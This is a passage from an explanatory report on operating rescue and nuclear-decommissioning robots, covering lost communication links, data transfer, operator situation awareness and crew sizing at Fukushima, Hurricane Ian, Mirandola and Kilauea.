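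A relay therefore increases a robot's range but does not make the link more reliable. Suppose the cable and the radio link fail independently, and each has a 95% chance of lasting through the mission. The robot in front needs both, so its chance of losing contact is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 10%. If it could reach the operator directly by either cable or radio, it would lose contact only if both failed, and the chance of that would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Inside a reactor building, the radio usually can't reach the operator, so this second arrangement is seldom available. The radio on Quince 2 was useful only if another robot could bring a working link near it.

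The crews were also exposed to radiation because they drove remote-controlled robots from places close to the reactors. The plant had no communication network that would have let them work from farther away.

*Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi* (Asama, 2024) reviews the robots that could not be recovered from the plant. Asama lists communication failures, operating errors and radiation damage as direct causes, and untested prototypes and unknown surroundings as underlying causes. To address communication failures, he proposes combining wired and wireless links and installing radio infrastructure in the buildings. *Design and Mounting Advanced Wireless Communication Equipment on the Crawler-type Robots* (Nishiyama, Iwai and colleagues, 2020) describes new radio equipment for the ground robots of Japan's nuclear emergency team.

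### From the buildings into the reactors

About 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris remain in the three reactors. In 2024, TEPCO tried to take the first sample from unit 2 with Telesco, an extendable device that workers push into the containment vessel through a pipe. It needed a week to reach the debris and another to come out. The first attempt, on 22 August, never began because workers had put the pipes that push the device in the wrong order, which delayed the work by nearly three weeks. ABC News' *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample* reports that in September, Telesco was close to its target when two of its four cameras stopped sending pictures to the control room. Technicians switched the cameras off and on and reconnected cables, but this did not restore the pictures.

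Telesco's operators had lost part of their view but could apparently still move the device. They suspended the mission because they could not see the gripper and its surroundings well enough to pick up a fragment. This was probably right, because although waiting delayed the work, moving the device blind could have left it stuck in the only route to the debris.

TEPCO suspected that radiation had damaged the cameras or their power supply. Asama describes software that could help by combining images from four wide-angle cameras into a view of the robot from above. In a test with a radiation source, the first camera failed after 23 minutes and the last after 94, and the software rebuilt the view from those that still worked. The operator's view would get worse as cameras failed, but she would not lose it completely until none worked.

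TEPCO had since removed about 0.9 grams of debris in two rounds by October 2026, roughly a billionth of the total. On 2 October it began inserting a robotic arm into unit 2, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). The arm is to cut away rails and cables with water jets and collect images and 3D data for about half a year. TEPCO expects the next retrieval in 2027 and hopes to remove several grams.

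TEPCO flew very small drones inside unit 3's containment vessel 21 times in March 2026. Kommersant's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026) reports that TEPCO used the video to build a 3D map and found a hole up to 3 metres across in the bottom of the reactor vessel, through which it plans to remove debris. Large-scale retrieval there will begin in the 2037 financial year at the earliest, according to Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026).

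Japan's government and TEPCO also want robots that need less steering, and plan to found a consortium by the end of 2026 on using AI-controlled robots at the plant, according to 김 (2026) in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Such robots might cope better with a lost link, but so far they plan only to discuss them.

### What should the robot do by itself?

The best time to deal with a lost link is before it happens. Most control screens show signal strength as a bar or a percentage, so the operator can see that the signal is weak but not which way to drive to improve it. Parasuraman and colleagues put a directional antenna on each corner of a ground robot and compared the four signals to estimate the gradient **g**, the direction in which the signal grows fastest. If the robot moves with velocity **v**, the expected change in signal strength *R* is

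d*R*/d*t* = **g** · **v**

The result is positive when the robot drives towards better reception and negative when it drives away. A frame around the video is green on the side with the stronger signal and red on the side with the weaker one.

In eight test drives, the estimate correctly predicted 74% of the rises in signal strength and 83% of the falls. For the other 17% of falls, it predicted a rise, which is the more dangerous error. In a search for symbols in an indoor maze, people who used the interface still found more objects and aborted fewer missions because of connection problems than people with a signal bar. A maze is much tidier than a damaged reactor building, so the benefit in a disaster could be smaller.

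Once the link has gone, only the software on board can act. It has five main options.

| Response | What the robot needs on board | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | A timer that detects missing commands; a drone must also be able to hover or land | Nobody can restore contact before the battery runs out, or the robot blocks the only way in |
| Retrace its path | A record of its route and sensors good enough to follow it backwards | The route has changed, or the robot's own cable lies across it |
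| Return directly | A reliable position, a map or clear airspace, and obstacle detection | Satellite positioning is unreliable, or walls and ceilings are in the way |
| Continue the task | Enough autonomy to finish it and storage for the data | The task needs human judgement, or people and aircraft may enter the area |
| Drop a relay | Spare relays, a way to release them and a warning that the signal is weakening | The contact has already gone, or more delay would make steering impossible |

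Stopping is the simplest response and needs the least equipment, but it works only if someone can reach the robot. For Quince, the battery was a tighter limit than the radiation. At 40 millisieverts of gamma radiation an hour, a robot would take about 250 hours to receive the dose used in the electronics test, whereas a PackBot's battery lasted about four hours in use. A stationary robot uses less power, but a crew would still probably have had to organise a rescue within a day or so.

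Retracing might have saved the Solem robot, which was already on its way out. Retracing would have been much harder for Quince, which had two flights of stairs to descend and a damaged cable nearby.

When they lose their link, many drones climb to a preset height and fly straight back to their launch point. This is sensible above a beach, but at Hurricane Ian crews also flew drones inside damaged buildings, out of sight and with much poorer satellite positioning. Manzini, Murphy and Merrick (2023), in *Quantitative Data Analysis*, report that one of these drones hit an overhead obstacle. A drone that climbed automatically there would risk the same accident. Ground robots have a similar problem with direction. S.H. switched his PackBot on outdoors so that it could receive satellite signals, but he could not rely on its compass directions once it was inside.

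A mapping drone that loses its link can often continue, because it follows a programmed route and stores its pictures on board. But squads at Hurricane Ian frequently had to pause for crewed aircraft, and nobody can tell a drone to pause without a link.

A robot that drops radio relays, as some did in the DARPA underground contest, must release each one before it loses the signal. Hada and Takizawa, in *Development of Communication Technology for Search and Rescue Robots*, list the weaknesses of wireless-only relay chains: low data rates, poor reliability, delay and limits on where the relays can be placed. One reason is that a relay with a single radio channel can't receive and transmit at the same time. They combined cables with radio relays and drove a robot from about 700 metres away in tests at sites such as an underground shopping area.

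The crew has to choose among these responses before the mission, because they can't change the setting once the link is lost. They also have to decide how long the software should wait before responding. When the truck drove over the PackBots' cable, contact came back within moments. If the robots had turned for home at the first interruption, they might have run over the cable themselves. If the wait is too long, a robot that could have reversed into better reception uses up its battery. One setting may not suit a whole mission, since hovering is reasonable outside a building but may be dangerous in a narrow stairwell. An old setting can be worse than none, as at Kilauea, where an altitude limit was left over from a previous flight.

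### When the data cannot leave the disaster area

A drone crew can have a perfect control link and still be unable to get its results to the people who need them. *Wireless Network Demands of Data Products from Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Manzini, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) documents how this happened at Hurricane Ian. The 34 missions of the first four days produced 636 gigabytes of pictures and video, an average of 18.7 gigabytes per mission. The total is slightly too high because one squad accidentally copied its data twice.

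The time to upload *D* gigabytes at *R* megabits per second is

*T* = 8000*D* / 3600*R* hours

Transferring the data from an average mission would take 4.2 hours at an assumed speed of 10 megabits per second. A few missions produced most of the data, so transfer times vary widely.

| Data to upload | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|
| Median mission, 8.4 GB | 1.9 hours |
| Average mission, 18.7 GB | 4.2 hours |
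| 95th-percentile mission, 60.2 GB | 13.4 hours |
| Everything from 1 October, 369 GB | 82 hours |

The time in the last row is longer than the 72 hours that responders usually count as the response phase. The squads' data also arrived all at once, at the end of the day.

The team had six ways to connect, including two satellite packages, but none could handle this volume. Data managers first drove to a university 40 minutes away, but its wireless network was also too slow. They then drove every night to the nearest emergency operations centre with an intact wired connection. A car that carries the 369 gigabytes from 1 October in 40 minutes moves them at an average of 1.2 gigabits per second, not counting the time to copy the files. Manzini and colleagues estimate that a wireless connection would need about 18 megabits per second to beat driving for a typical mission, and 133 for the largest.

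Storing all the data on board also means it can be lost with the robot. One drone lost power above Fort Myers Beach during a mapping mission, and its pictures were lost because they existed only on its memory card. At Fukushima, TEPCO lost Quince but kept the readings. A crew that can't send all its data during the flight could still send a few low-resolution pictures, so that a crash does not destroy everything.

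Manzini and colleagues recommend more processing in the field. A laptop can turn the pictures from a mapping flight into a rough map in under an hour, though squads at Hurricane Ian generally had neither the time nor the software. A rough map would be quicker to send than the pictures and would help the squad check its work. Two mapping missions at Hurricane Ian produced unusable pictures because a software fault had tilted the camera by about 45 degrees. With a map made on the spot, the squad could have noticed the fault while it was still close enough to fly again.

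## Why do operators lose track of what the robot is seeing and doing?

Even with a good link, the operator still has to understand the video. Fatigue may help explain why searchers at the World Trade Center overlooked remains in the video from the steel beam. A robot's camera also shows much less than a person on the spot would see.

### What the camera leaves out

An operator has to work out what is around the robot from a picture on a screen, often from a single camera close to the ground. Someone walking through the same damaged building could feel the slope of the floor, hear debris shift behind her and turn her head to check how she came in.

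With a camera that has a 50-degree field of view, the operator would need eight pictures to see all the way around the robot. When the robot is half a metre from a wall, she sees a strip of the wall less than half a metre wide.

The camera's low position hides even more. If a camera at height *h* looks over an obstacle of height *k* at distance *d*, the obstacle hides a length of floor equal to

*dk* / (*h* − *k*)

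For an adult whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the floor, a 10-centimetre-high lump of concrete one metre away hides about 7 centimetres of the floor behind it. For a robot camera 15 centimetres up, the same lump hides 2 metres of floor, which could include a hole. An obstacle as tall as the camera hides all the floor behind it.

A single camera gives no direct measure of size. A 30-centimetre gap one metre away looks the same as a 60-centimetre gap two metres away, and the robot may fit through only one of them. People normally judge scale from familiar objects, but rubble contains few that are still whole.

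The camera also leans when the robot leans, so the picture can look level while the robot is about to tip over. In an intact corridor, the door frames would show the slope, but a collapsed building has few reliable vertical lines. The operator also can't feel a track slipping or the robot's underside resting on a rock, so when the picture stops changing, they may not know whether the robot is stuck or the video has frozen.

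The operator has to assemble fragments of what the robot sees into a map in her head, and small errors grow as the robot moves. If she misjudges one turn by 15 degrees, after another 20 metres the robot is about 5 metres from where she thinks it is. She could then report a victim in the wrong room.

An operator can steer well without understanding what the robot is seeing, because avoiding a brick requires only a view of the next metre or so. She can drive through a room without touching anything and not know which room it was, or that the grey shape she avoided was a sleeve. In Endsley's terms, she perceived an obstacle without comprehending the scene.

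### Moonlight in Miami

Burke (2004) studied the problem in *Moonlight in Miami* by analysing what five operators of teleoperated robots said to their teammates during a 16-hour disaster drill for rescue workers. The average run lasted less than 15 minutes.

The operators spent more time gathering information about the robot and its surroundings than navigating. They had trouble relating the robot's view to what they knew of the site and asked teammates for help. Much of the talk was about how the picture on the screen fit with what someone already knew, or about where to search next. Operators with good situation awareness talked more about search strategy and the robot's location, gave more instructions, and described more of what they saw. Burke concluded that searching with a robot is a job for a team rather than an individual.

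Some of the time operators spend looking is useful, because the robot is there to search. The time they spend working out where the robot is and which way it faces is more worrying, because a person in the rubble would usually know both. Practice might reduce this time. Burke suggested that operators need a new mental model to filter and understand a robot's data, but one drill with five people can't show how much of the difficulty would remain once they had one.

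Burke, Murphy and their colleagues later turned the method into a formal coding system, which they describe in *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction* (2004). Two to four cameras record the robot's view, the operator's face and, where possible, her hands and the robot itself. Trained raters then classify each statement by speaker, listener, topic, grammatical form and purpose. When an operator reports what the robot sees, the raters infer that she has perceived and understood it. When she states a plan, they infer that she has looked ahead. The weakness of this method is that an operator can misread the scene and still give confident reports and plans, or understand it and say nothing. The researchers recommend combining the system with other measures, such as ratings by experts on site.

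### Are two operators nine times better?

*Up from the Rubble* (2005) summarises lessons from CRASAR's work at three disasters and nine realistic exercises. The first is that the major bottleneck in robot autonomy is building situation awareness, not autonomous navigation. If so, a robot that drives itself through rubble takes over the easier part of the operator's job. The second is to treat the robot as a source of information for a team of experts, rather than as a vehicle that someone has to control.

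The two bottlenecks partly overlap. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer et al., 2005) points out that studies of the World Trade Center, the Miami drill and robot competitions all found that poor understanding hampered navigation as well. In the paper's design, the robot avoids collisions by itself and builds a map that shows the operator where it is and what it plans to do. Some autonomy can therefore improve awareness if it also gives the operator information.

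The abstract of *Up from the Rubble* also states that two operators working together are nine times more likely to find a victim, but it gives neither the experiment nor the sample size. The most likely source is a 2002 field exercise in Connecticut, where Burke and Murphy studied 28 robot operators. In their summary of that work, Burke and colleagues report that operators with higher situation awareness performed better. Operators who talked more with teammates about the task's goals had higher awareness ratings and found the victim more often. The summary does not include the factor of nine, so the connection is only a guess.

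If the guess is right, the number may compare operators who talked a lot with operators who talked little, rather than one operator with two. An able operator might both talk more and find more victims, and someone who has just seen what looks like a boot has more to talk about.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe if we take "nine times more likely" literally. Single operators would have to find the victim in no more than 11% of searches, because pairs can't succeed more than 100% of the time. A second pair of eyes can't explain such a gap either. If each person has a probability *p* of noticing the victim and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them notices is

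1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*²

This is at most double *p*. To do nine times better, the two people would have to change how they search instead of just checking the same picture twice.

The factor of nine may instead be a ratio of odds, which statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes often produce. In an invented example, 4 of 14 operators in one group find the victim, and 11 of 14 do in the other. The odds are 4 to 10 and 11 to 3, a ratio of about nine, although the second group is only 2.75 times as likely to succeed. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of odds would run from about 1.6 to 51, so an experiment with 28 people could yield a factor of nine and leave the true effect very uncertain. The claim is a reason to expect a second person to help, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how much.

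*RSVP* (Burke, 2006) gives firmer evidence from a later experiment. At exercises in California and New Jersey, 25 pairs of rescue workers used a robot to search a rubble pile for mannequins. The experiment varied whether the two could share the robot's view and whether they worked side by side or apart. Sharing the view predicted how many mannequins a pair found, but the result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.05), and differences between the two sites complicated it.

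After the search, the pairs drew maps of it as a test of their mental models. Sharing the view did not predict better maps or better teamwork ratings. This fits poorly with another lesson of *Up from the Rubble*, that shared pictures help a team by building shared mental models. The second person may instead have helped by catching things the first one missed. Pairs who worked apart drew richer maps than pairs who sat together, the opposite of what Burke expected. They may have had to put more into words, but the experiment can't show whether that was the reason.

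### Mistakes at rescue competitions

Competitions let researchers watch different teams on the same course. In *Rescuing Interfaces*, Yanco and Drury report on three years of the AAAI Robot Rescue Competition, where robots search a mock disaster site for victims. With Jean Scholtz, they also analysed critical incidents, such as a robot damaging itself or the arena. Most happened because the operator wasn't sufficiently aware of the robot or its surroundings.

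Typically, the operator turns the camera to one side to examine something and forgets to turn it back. The joystick still steers relative to the robot's body, so pushing it forward moves the robot in a direction she can't see. The picture doesn't reveal the mistake, because a view to the left looks just like a view ahead. She may notice the scene sliding sideways, or she may not realize until the robot hits a wall. An on-screen arrow showing the camera's direction would help, as would a camera that turns forward again when the robot starts to move. At Hurricane Ian, tilted cameras caused a different problem, spoiling the maps without affecting the flight.

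Yanco and Drury found in 2004 that operators in a competition stopped everything else for an average of 30% of their time to acquire or regain situation awareness, even though they were racing against the clock. The share was higher in the Miami drill, but that figure could include time when operators gathered information while talking or driving.

A rescue worker using an unfamiliar robot might well make more of these mistakes than a developer driving her own, but the rescue worker would also have colleagues to help, as the operators in Miami did.

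### A second robot to watch the first

A view of the robot from outside shows much of what the onboard camera misses, including whether the robot is leaning, how close it is to a door frame and whether the gripper has touched an object. Germany's nuclear emergency organisation, Kerntechnische Hilfsdienst (KHG), sends a small camera robot to follow the main one on every remote mission, and each robot has its own operator.

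*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day KHG exercise in which robotics researchers trained as operators. The main robot, Telemax, had four cameras and an arm. As a warm-up, the trainees drove it out of a crowded warehouse and used its gripper to build a small slide from wooden blocks. They struggled with poor light, a narrow field of view and delayed video.

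The main mission simulated a radioactive accident in a closed room. The operator had to hook a wire loop over the door handle, reverse the robot to pull the door open and drive it over a steep ramp at the threshold. Inside, she had to find an object the size of an AA battery, put it into a shielded container and close the lid, then back the robot out and shut the door.

Three trainees completed the task in an average of 65 minutes. The robot had four cameras and another one following it, but two of the trainees still needed a spotter to guide them out. The spotter was standing near the robot for safety and could not have been there in a real accident. Tired operators also made many unnecessary movements.

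The second robot may still have helped. The operators were trainees, and nobody ran the mission without the second robot, so they might have done worse with only Telemax's own cameras. KHG's use of an extra robot and operator on every mission is also some evidence of a benefit, since an organisation founded in 1977 has had time to drop practices that don't work, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

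An observer robot can block the only doorway, and its cable can snag. When the two robots face each other, left in one picture is right in the other, so the main operator has to translate between them or ask her colleague to. This may be manageable during a slow job at a door but harder when the robot is sliding down a heap of debris.

### Maps and fused displays

A map shows operators where the robot has been, so they don't have to remember its route or reconstruct it from video. As the robot moves, a laser scanner (lidar) measures distances to surrounding surfaces, and software combines the measurements into a three-dimensional map.

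Maps and video help operators keep track of different things. Eight rescue experts each tried an interface built around a 3D map and one built around video. The map interface gave them better awareness of the robot's location and condition, while the video interface gave them better awareness of its surroundings and activities. For example, an operator can use a map to see that the robot is in the second room on the left, but still needs video to recognise a person's hand.

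A fused display places the live video inside the map, where the camera is pointing and at the same angle. This should keep operators from forgetting where the camera is pointed, because the picture on the map turns with it. Operators have done better with fused displays than with separate video and map windows, both in simulation and with real robots. However, the test environments were flat, so these results are weak evidence about a robot that pitches and rolls over rubble.

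Fusing data can also hide what a sensor has not seen. In *ASAP-MO*, Vannini, Dubois and colleagues (2025) simulated a nuclear inspection with two ground robots and one control station. A 500-kilogram robot mapped the outside of a building and sent the map to a 65-kilogram robot, which extended it indoors after the operator marked roughly where the smaller robot stood. Bright lamps stood in for radioactive sources. When the camera picture was bright enough, the software coloured the lidar points in view red, orange or yellow according to their distance. Points the camera had not seen stayed blue.

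The system missed some lamps on the ground close to the robot. They were in full view of the camera and the brightness reading was high, but the lidar was scanning parallel to the ground and had no points there to colour, so the map showed only blue. A careful operator might take blue to mean that nobody had checked the area, but one in a hurry could easily take it to mean that the area was safe. The team knew that colouring the stored map instead of the latest scan would solve the problem, but this took too long to run during the mission.

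### Does more data help?

Extra data seems to help when it saves the operator work, as a map does when she no longer has to remember the route, but it adds work when she has to reconcile it with everything else on the screen. In the lamp case, the operator could have avoided the error only by comparing the map with the video and knowing why they disagreed. Vannini and colleagues conclude that the operator has to understand the system's limits. That gives her something new to learn, even though the display was meant to simplify her work.

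Controlling both robots from one place simplified the setup, but the operator had to know both machines and check all the settings each time she switched between them. Sending more data also requires a better radio link. The team changed to a lower radio frequency, which passed through walls more easily but carried less data. Camera images and 3D points then got through only when the robot was in direct line of sight of the station, so the team kept the raw data on the robots and sent only a view of each robot's screen.

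The trials lasted 5.6 hours and covered 5.86 kilometres, but the operator could see the robot directly 68% of the time. They are therefore better evidence that the mapping works than that it helps an operator who can't see the robot. The trials also included no comparison with a simpler display.

Chiou and colleagues attribute most of the performance loss at KHG to the operator's limited attention. She had to interpret poor pictures and control a complicated arm at the same time, and each task left less attention for the other. A fifth camera on Telemax would probably have helped little, because she would have had to watch it too.

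Another approach is to let people choose what to share. Murphy tried letting experts circle or highlight places on a drone's live video so the pilot could see exactly what they meant, and found that it helped significantly. The markings add very little data, and they replace a confusing conversation about which crack in which wall the expert is describing.

Mizuki, Toups Dugas and Raubal (2026) extend the idea to a map in CoMap, part of a virtual-reality training game about a fire. The commander sees the scene from above, through a drone and base maps, while a responder checks for hazards on the ground. Both draw on a shared 3D sketch map, which contains only what one of them thought worth recording. This could make it much easier to read than a full laser scan, but someone has to stop and draw, and the map will omit anything neither noticed. The responder in the game is also a person at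 the scene, who can turn her head far more easily than an operator can turn a robot.

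## How many people does a robot need, and what overloads them?

A second operator, a spotter or an observer robot can help a crew understand what is going on, but each one makes the crew larger. Researchers work out how large the crew should be in two ways. Some list the jobs to be done and add up the people needed. Others calculate how many robots a single operator can keep working. For the same four drones, the first method can give a crew of nine and the second a crew of one.

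### Adding up people

Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed a formula for a safe human-robot ratio in 2010, based on their field studies:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

A payload is the equipment a robot carries to do its job, usually a camera. One drone with one camera therefore needs three people, which matches Murphy's rule for flying close to damaged buildings. Four drones with a camera each need 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 people.

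The result is a baseline, and anyone who wants a smaller crew should first explain why it would not put the mission at unacceptable risk. A ground robot often needs no safety officer, for example, so two people may be enough. Murphy and Burke decide which jobs one person can combine by considering what each crew member has to look at. A pilot who must watch the drone can't also study a crack on a screen. CRASAR's *Quick Guide For Agencies Flying small Unmanned Aerial Systems (SUAS) for Emergencies* describes a crew at a 2016 flood with Murphy as pilot, a colleague as visual safety officer and two others who took turns as data manager.

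The formula has no term for autonomy, so a drone that follows a programmed route over a field counts the same as one that a pilot steers between damaged walls. The formula also leaves out much of the support work. *Is The UAV Control Ratio the Right Question?* points out that a single drone can need a team to launch, control, direct, recover and maintain it.

### Dividing one person's attention

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention from its operator. Interaction time is how long she must then spend on it before she can leave it again. One robot takes up this share of her attention:

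interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

The number of robots she can operate at once is the fan-out. If she has nothing else to do, it is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

Suppose a ground robot can drive along a clear corridor for 60 seconds before it needs 20 seconds of help. It takes up a quarter of the operator's attention, so she can run four such robots. While one drives alone, she has just enough time to help the other three. If the robots then reach rubble, where they can drive alone for only 20 seconds, each takes up half of her attention and she can run only two, even though neither she nor the robots have changed.

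Olsen and Wood note in *Fan-out* that fan-out rises when robots tolerate more neglect or need less interaction time. In the corridor, either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise it from four to seven. A clearer display could therefore raise fan-out as much as better navigation software.

The calculation so far leaves out the time an operator needs to work out what happened while she was looking elsewhere. If this takes 10 seconds per visit, each visit lasts 30 seconds instead of 20. The fan-out falls to three in the corridor and 1.7 in the rubble, where in practice she can control only one robot. Scholtz included this time in an analysis of semi-autonomous vehicles in arid and wooded terrain, *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*. She concluded that it was feasible for one operator to control two vehicles in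 either terrain.

Neglect time also helps only if the operator is willing to use it. In December 2011, Italian firefighters each used a ground robot to explore a mock accident in a real tunnel after 45 minutes of training. Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues report in *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue* that all the firefighters began by letting the robot navigate, then took back control after about five metres, where the route became harder and there was more to look at. The navigation was slow and sometimes failed, and the firefighters often couldn't tell whether the robot had reached its goal. The trial can't separate the effect of these problems from a lack of trust. Either way, the robot's usable neglect time was shorter than its designers had intended.

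### When two robots need help at once

The fan-out formula assumes that the robots take turns. Real robots don't, so some have to wait while the operator deals with others.

Suppose instead that each robot runs into trouble after 60 seconds on average, and that helping it takes 20 seconds on average. If both times vary randomly and follow an exponential distribution, a standard queueing model gives the results below. The last column shows the average number of robots working or receiving help, excluding those waiting.

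| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait for help | Robots not waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 5 seconds | 1.9 |
| 3 | 65% | 12 seconds | 2.6 |
| 4 | 79% | 21 seconds | 3.2 |
| 5 | 89% | 32 seconds | 3.6 |
| 6 | 95% | 47 seconds | 3.8 |

With four robots, the operator is idle for a fifth of the time, but each robot still waits for help about as long as the help takes. The last column never reaches four, however many robots she adds, because each active robot needs a quarter of her attention on average. Fan-out is therefore an upper bound that she can approach only by letting robots queue. If all four robots entered the rubble, they would keep her busy 98% of the time and get no more done than two robots that never had to wait.

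Even this is optimistic for a disaster, because the model assumes the robots run into problems independently. If a radio failure or a cloud of dust stops all four at once, the last one waits a minute. The wait only delays a ground robot on a level floor, but a hovering drone uses up its battery and may drift into a wall.

*Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) uses almost the same formula for a different purpose. A person teaches robot arms by demonstrating parts of a task, and software carries out the rest. The arms queue for her, and the goal is to keep her busy all the time. If she completes demonstrations at rate *R*<sub>H</sub> and each arm finishes its own part at rate *R*<sub>T</sub>, the fleet needs at least

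1 + *R*<sub>H</sub> / *R*<sub>T</sub>

arms. With 20 seconds per demonstration and 60 seconds for the arm's part, the answer is again four. The most robots that an operator can theoretically supervise is thus also the fewest that leave her no free time. This is efficient for collecting training data, since a waiting arm costs little. In a disaster, it would leave the supervisor no time to notice a robot that is in trouble but hasn't asked for help.

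### What the operator does besides driving

Kruijff and Janíček's team also tested ground robots in January 2011 with firefighters who had never used one. The firefighters spent only about half their time navigating.

Much of the rest of an operator's work comes from the payload. She has to aim the camera, adjust to the light, decide whether a shape matters and perhaps record it. She also has to watch the battery and radio signal, tell colleagues what she sees, and listen for warnings about people or aircraft nearby. The commander may ask for another look at a room she has just left. If these tasks take half her time, she can handle only two robots in the corridor instead of four, or one in the rubble instead of two.

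Giving some of this work to other people helps, but they then have to talk to one another. In July 2011, the same project ran 45-minute missions with a ground robot and a drone in settings that included a residential building "on fire". Six people ran the two robots, one more than Murphy and Burke's formula would give. The mission commander, the ground robot's operator and a mission specialist sat in a control post, while the drone's operator and two safety directors stood near the robots.

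Doubling a crew from three people to six raises the number of pairs who can talk to each other from three to 15. Kruijff and colleagues found that the commander and the ground robot's operator produced the most radio traffic, and that the commander always took the lead in the most effective teams. Loosely defined roles did little harm when the work was calm, but under stress they could break up the team altogether, as people received orders from several colleagues and the radio became overloaded. An extra person therefore reduces the operator's load only if everyone knows who may give her instructions.

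### Two churches in Mirandola

Earthquakes in May 2012 badly damaged the historic centre of Mirandola in northern Italy. The national fire corps asked the same EU-funded project, NIFTi, to inspect the church of San Francesco and the cathedral, parts of which firefighters could not enter. *Rescue Robots at Earthquake-Hit Mirandola, Italy* (Kruijff, Tretyakov and colleagues, 2012) describes the July deployment. The crews made nine drone flights totalling 42 minutes and five ground robot runs totalling about two hours and 25 minutes.

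Each robot had a team of three. The drone had an operator, a mission specialist who guided him to the targets, and a safety commander from the fire corps. The ground robot had an operator, a mission specialist, and a technician who looked after the network and computers. A fire corps officer commanded the whole mission. The two robots never worked in the same area at the same time, partly because of the dust and the radio network.

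Both operators were still overloaded. The ground robot's operator had to keep switching between the camera picture and a 3D map of the robot's position on the rubble. He needed the map to set the robot's rear flippers, the movable tracks that kept it from tipping over. When the mission specialist asked him to turn the camera towards something, he tended to lose track of which way the robot was facing, so the team gave him preset camera positions. He could at least stop the robot and rest for a moment.

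The drone's operator stood at the church entrance and flew it along a damaged aisle, with a clear area of less than one square metre for take-off and landing. Nobody could have retrieved the drone after a crash. Its software was supposed to make steering easier by interpreting his commands relative to his own position, whichever way the drone was facing. This depended on a magnetic compass, and metal bars in the church disturbed it, so the drone sometimes turned suddenly. The function had worked outdoors, but in the church it added to the corrections he had to make.

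Flights averaged no more than five minutes, but the operator was so stressed by the end that his landings became rough. The drone hit the entrance door several times and broke three propellers. For the first two missions, the mission specialist sat some distance away, watching the video through goggles. The team then moved him next to the operator, where he could help watch the drone.

A flight at the cathedral's bell tower gives some support to counting payloads separately, as Murphy and Burke do. The operator planned to hold the drone still by satellite positioning and then aim the camera. Wind made this impossible, so he flew entirely by hand. Shortly before landing, he noticed that the camera was pointing upwards and had filmed the wrong part of the tower. Almost all the footage from the first four minutes of the six-minute flight was unusable, and he had to make a second approach. The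 team concluded that someone other than the pilot should control the camera unless the drone is fully autonomous.

Kruijff and colleagues judged the overload by observation and did not measure workload, so the deployment can't show how much a third or fourth person helps. Still, three people per robot were not enough to prevent overload when one of them had a job he could not pause. A drone that reliably held its position whenever he released the controls might have relieved him more than another colleague would have.

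### How an emergency uses up attention

Murphy's account of off-normal conditions helps explain why a crew that copes well in training may not cope in a disaster. The robot, the mission, the people, the robot's surroundings and the people's surroundings can each change. These changes increase three demands on the operator: carrying out the task, making sense of a distant scene, and working with the rest of the team.

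A software update counts as a change in the robot, even if the crew did not ask for it. During Hurricane Harvey, a drone manufacturer issued a mandatory update that introduced a dangerous fault. The group of people around the robot can also change without planning, such as when experts and officials gather behind the pilot to look at her screen.

An emergency also reduces how much attention people can give, because they sleep badly, work long shifts and worry about the disaster. Suppose a routine flight uses 70% of a rested pilot's capacity. If exhaustion cuts that capacity by a third, the same flight needs slightly more than the pilot has left. Murphy's model has no units, so nobody can use it to calculate when a real pilot will reach this point.

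During the Kilauea eruption in 2018, five pilots using four models of drone made 28 flights by day and 16 by night between 14 and 19 May. They arrived jet-lagged and had no predictable schedule. The crews worked close enough to the volcano for the noise to be deafening, and often wore respirators against sulphur dioxide.

On the first night, four of the five things had changed. The drone had a new thermal camera, and the pilot had not flown that model for more than a month. He took off in the dark from a small site among power lines, wearing a gas mask. Compass interference made the drone change direction at random, as the metal bars had in Mirandola, but he completed the mission. The notable errors came later, in work that had become routine. They were the mapping mission that took three flights on 16 May and the leftover altitude limit on 17 May. Murphy argues that the only new factor was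 the crew's lack of sleep and rest, and suggests that the physical and mental effects of an emergency may be the main source of human error.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Murphy gives no measurements of how tired the pilots were. The first error may have been a software fault, and a rested pilot could also have overlooked the altitude limit. The crew's longest stretch of work lasted more than 24 hours on 17 and 18 May. Both errors happened before it ended, and Murphy describes none from the night between those dates, though exhausted people may also fail to notice their errors.

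Hurricane Michael, later that year, is an imperfect comparison. Eleven pilots in six squads worked from early morning until sunset on a predictable schedule, and squads with several pilots took turns flying. Murphy describes the errors there as minor, and most were mislabelled files that the data manager corrected. But the near miss between two drones also happened there, and it could have had worse consequences than either error at Kilauea. Murphy links it to an inexperienced squad and the unusual presence of another drone, so rest does not seem to protect a crew against that kind of mistake.

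Murphy expects crews to break fixed limits on working hours meant to prevent fatigue when lives are at stake. She also doubts that a crew should turn on extra autonomy only when its operators are exhausted, because the operators may not trust it and supervising it could tire them further. She asks why software good enough to take over from a tired pilot shouldn't be used all the time.

### When can one person supervise many robots?

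Reported crews range from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski's *How many Robots is too many?* reviews literature since 2000 on one person controlling several mobile robots. Of the 658 records found, only 35 met its criteria. Samantha Emerson, who leads a NASA-funded project on how many drones one person can oversee, said in 2025 that there was no systematic method for setting that number (*NASA awards Aptima contract to help define safe human-to-UAV ratios*, Military & Aerospace Electronics).

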